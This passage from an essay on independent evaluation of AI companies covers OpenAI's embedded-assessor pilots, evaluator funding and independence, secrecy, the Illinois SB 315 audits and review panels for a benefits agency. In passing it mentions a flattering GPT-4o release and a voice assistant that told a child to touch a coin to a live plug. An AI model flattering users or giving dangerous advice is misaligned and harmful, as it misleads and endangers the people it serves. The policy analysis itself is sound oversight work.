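NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who consider this much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the employees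 an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

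Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace but does not pay Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

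Transluce says it doesn't have employee-like access and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The publishing limit is a serious gap, because an internal model was behind most of the July attack. The board committee can still read those results, so people with authority over the company would learn of a bad one even if the public didn't.

Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still depend on the developer to pay for computing. If an investigation costs $400,000 in computing alone, a small non-profit can't easily continue after the company stops paying. An evaluator can also lose some independence without being paid. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since the main readers of its work are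 OpenAI's researchers.

A shared fund would reduce the evaluators' dependence on any one company. Developers could pay into it each year, and a separate body could choose and pay the evaluators. No developer could then punish an unwelcome report by withholding the next contract. The developers as a group could still stop paying into the fund, so their contributions would need to be binding for several years.

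### Secrecy and security

Developers have reason to worry that outside evaluators may learn valuable methods or overhear things unrelated to the review. *Embedded Assessments* recommends company laptops, limited permissions, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Under these rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, which may require the developer to send login credentials over the internet.

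Apollo Research adds that an evaluator can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This protects the developer, but readers have to trust a conclusion they can't check. An evaluator can earn some of that trust by publishing its methods and stating whether the withheld evidence affects its findings. A second evaluator with the same access could examine the evidence and say publicly whether it agrees.

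Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too, to protect their test questions. Those questions are difficult to keep private on a laptop that the developer controls, so an evaluator may need new ones for each round.

The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's report on an AI company. While reviews are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes on a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids, which is a good argument for requiring reviews of all AI companies.

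### The Illinois audits

The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first US state law with such a requirement and says the audits will start in 2028.

The same section of the law requires these developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A compliance audit can expose a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it. But a vague framework would presumably be easier to comply with than one that promises specific tests. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor wouldn't necessarily look for new dangers.

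Judged by the five tests, the rule mainly improves the choice of questions, because the law specifies what the auditor must check and the developer can't skip the audit in a bad year. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, so much will depend on how strictly the state interprets "independent".

An annual audit can also miss much of what happens between visits. If a company replaces its monitoring system in February and the auditor comes in December, a fault in the new system could last ten months. Embedded evaluators could look for such faults during the year, and the auditor could check whether the company fixed the ones they reported.

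### Do internal evaluators have blind spots?

Large developers already employ many evaluators, who know the systems far better than an outside reviewer could. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can, but argues that an outside group can build specialist knowledge by studying several companies.

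Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that internal evaluation alone can't make AI safe because it has structural blind spots. They blame commercial pressure to launch, test teams of mostly adult technical professionals, and testing that stops at release. As a result, they say, companies design tests around a typical adult and overlook children and older people. They cite, for example, a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

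A company can address two of Williams and Scurrell's three causes itself, by continuing to test after release and by hiring child psychologists and specialists in ageing. The third, commercial pressure, is the strongest argument for outside review, because the company can't remove it by hiring different staff. But Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that outside evaluators who depend on the company for money face the same conflict of interest.

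The collected incidents also can't show how often internal testing fails, because a fault that staff catch before release never becomes an incident. They don't show that outsiders would have done better, either. Williams and Scurrell, who belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, leave comparing internal and combined evaluation to future research. A company could run a comparison by planting 50 faults in a test system and giving an internal team and an outside team the same time to find them.

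So far, the evidence supports only the claim that outsiders can find important faults that insiders miss. METR's work at Anthropic is a clear example. But blind spots don't explain every failure. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts, and it could have overruled an outside reviewer just as easily unless it had agreed to answer objections before the launch.

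Williams and Scurrell's most practical proposal is to choose reviewers according to who could be harmed. Child psychologists would help test tools that children use, and experts on ageing would help test those that older people use. Automated tests would simulate users of different ages, and monitoring after release would compare each age group with its own normal pattern. A long session might be harmless for most adults but a sign of dependence in a teenager. Experts can't fully stand in for the people at risk, so an organisation should also consult those people directly.

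### What a small organisation can do

The benefits agency can't host a team of researchers for four months, but it can get independent feedback from other agencies and from applicants. Three agencies could review one another in a ring, with the first reviewing the second, the second the third, and the third the first. If only two agencies reviewed each other, each might go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment.

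The visiting reviewers could bring 100 invented applications, based on mistakes they had seen in their own office, and keep the correct answers to themselves. They would watch the tool process these cases and talk to caseworkers without a manager present. The agencies should agree beforehand that the reviewers may publish a short summary without personal data or security details. They should also agree beforehand that the agency under review will answer each finding within 30 days. The summary should list anything the reviewers asked to see and didn't get, as Transluce's report will.

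Peers may miss the same problems as the agency, especially if they bought the same tool, so the agency should also pay a panel of applicants. The housing charity could recruit 12 people and receive the year's budget in advance, so that the agency can't stop funding a panel it dislikes. At $30 an hour, four two-hour meetings would cost $2,880, plus the charity's time. The agency must check that these payments won't reduce anyone's benefits.

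The charity should deliberately include people from small groups, because a randomly chosen panel of 12 would have only about a one in five chance of including anyone from a group that made up 2% of applicants. The panel should see real letters with the names removed, figures on delays, and error rates for each subgroup. Members should choose at least half the topics, and the charity should publish their comments alongside the agency's replies.

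The panel's twelve members can help the evaluation team decide what to test, but they can't measure how often the tool fails. If three members say that a letter asking for documents reads like an accusation of fraud, the team can grade 200 similar letters for tone. The team should report the result at the next panel meeting, along with any change to the letter and the date applicants will start receiving the new version.
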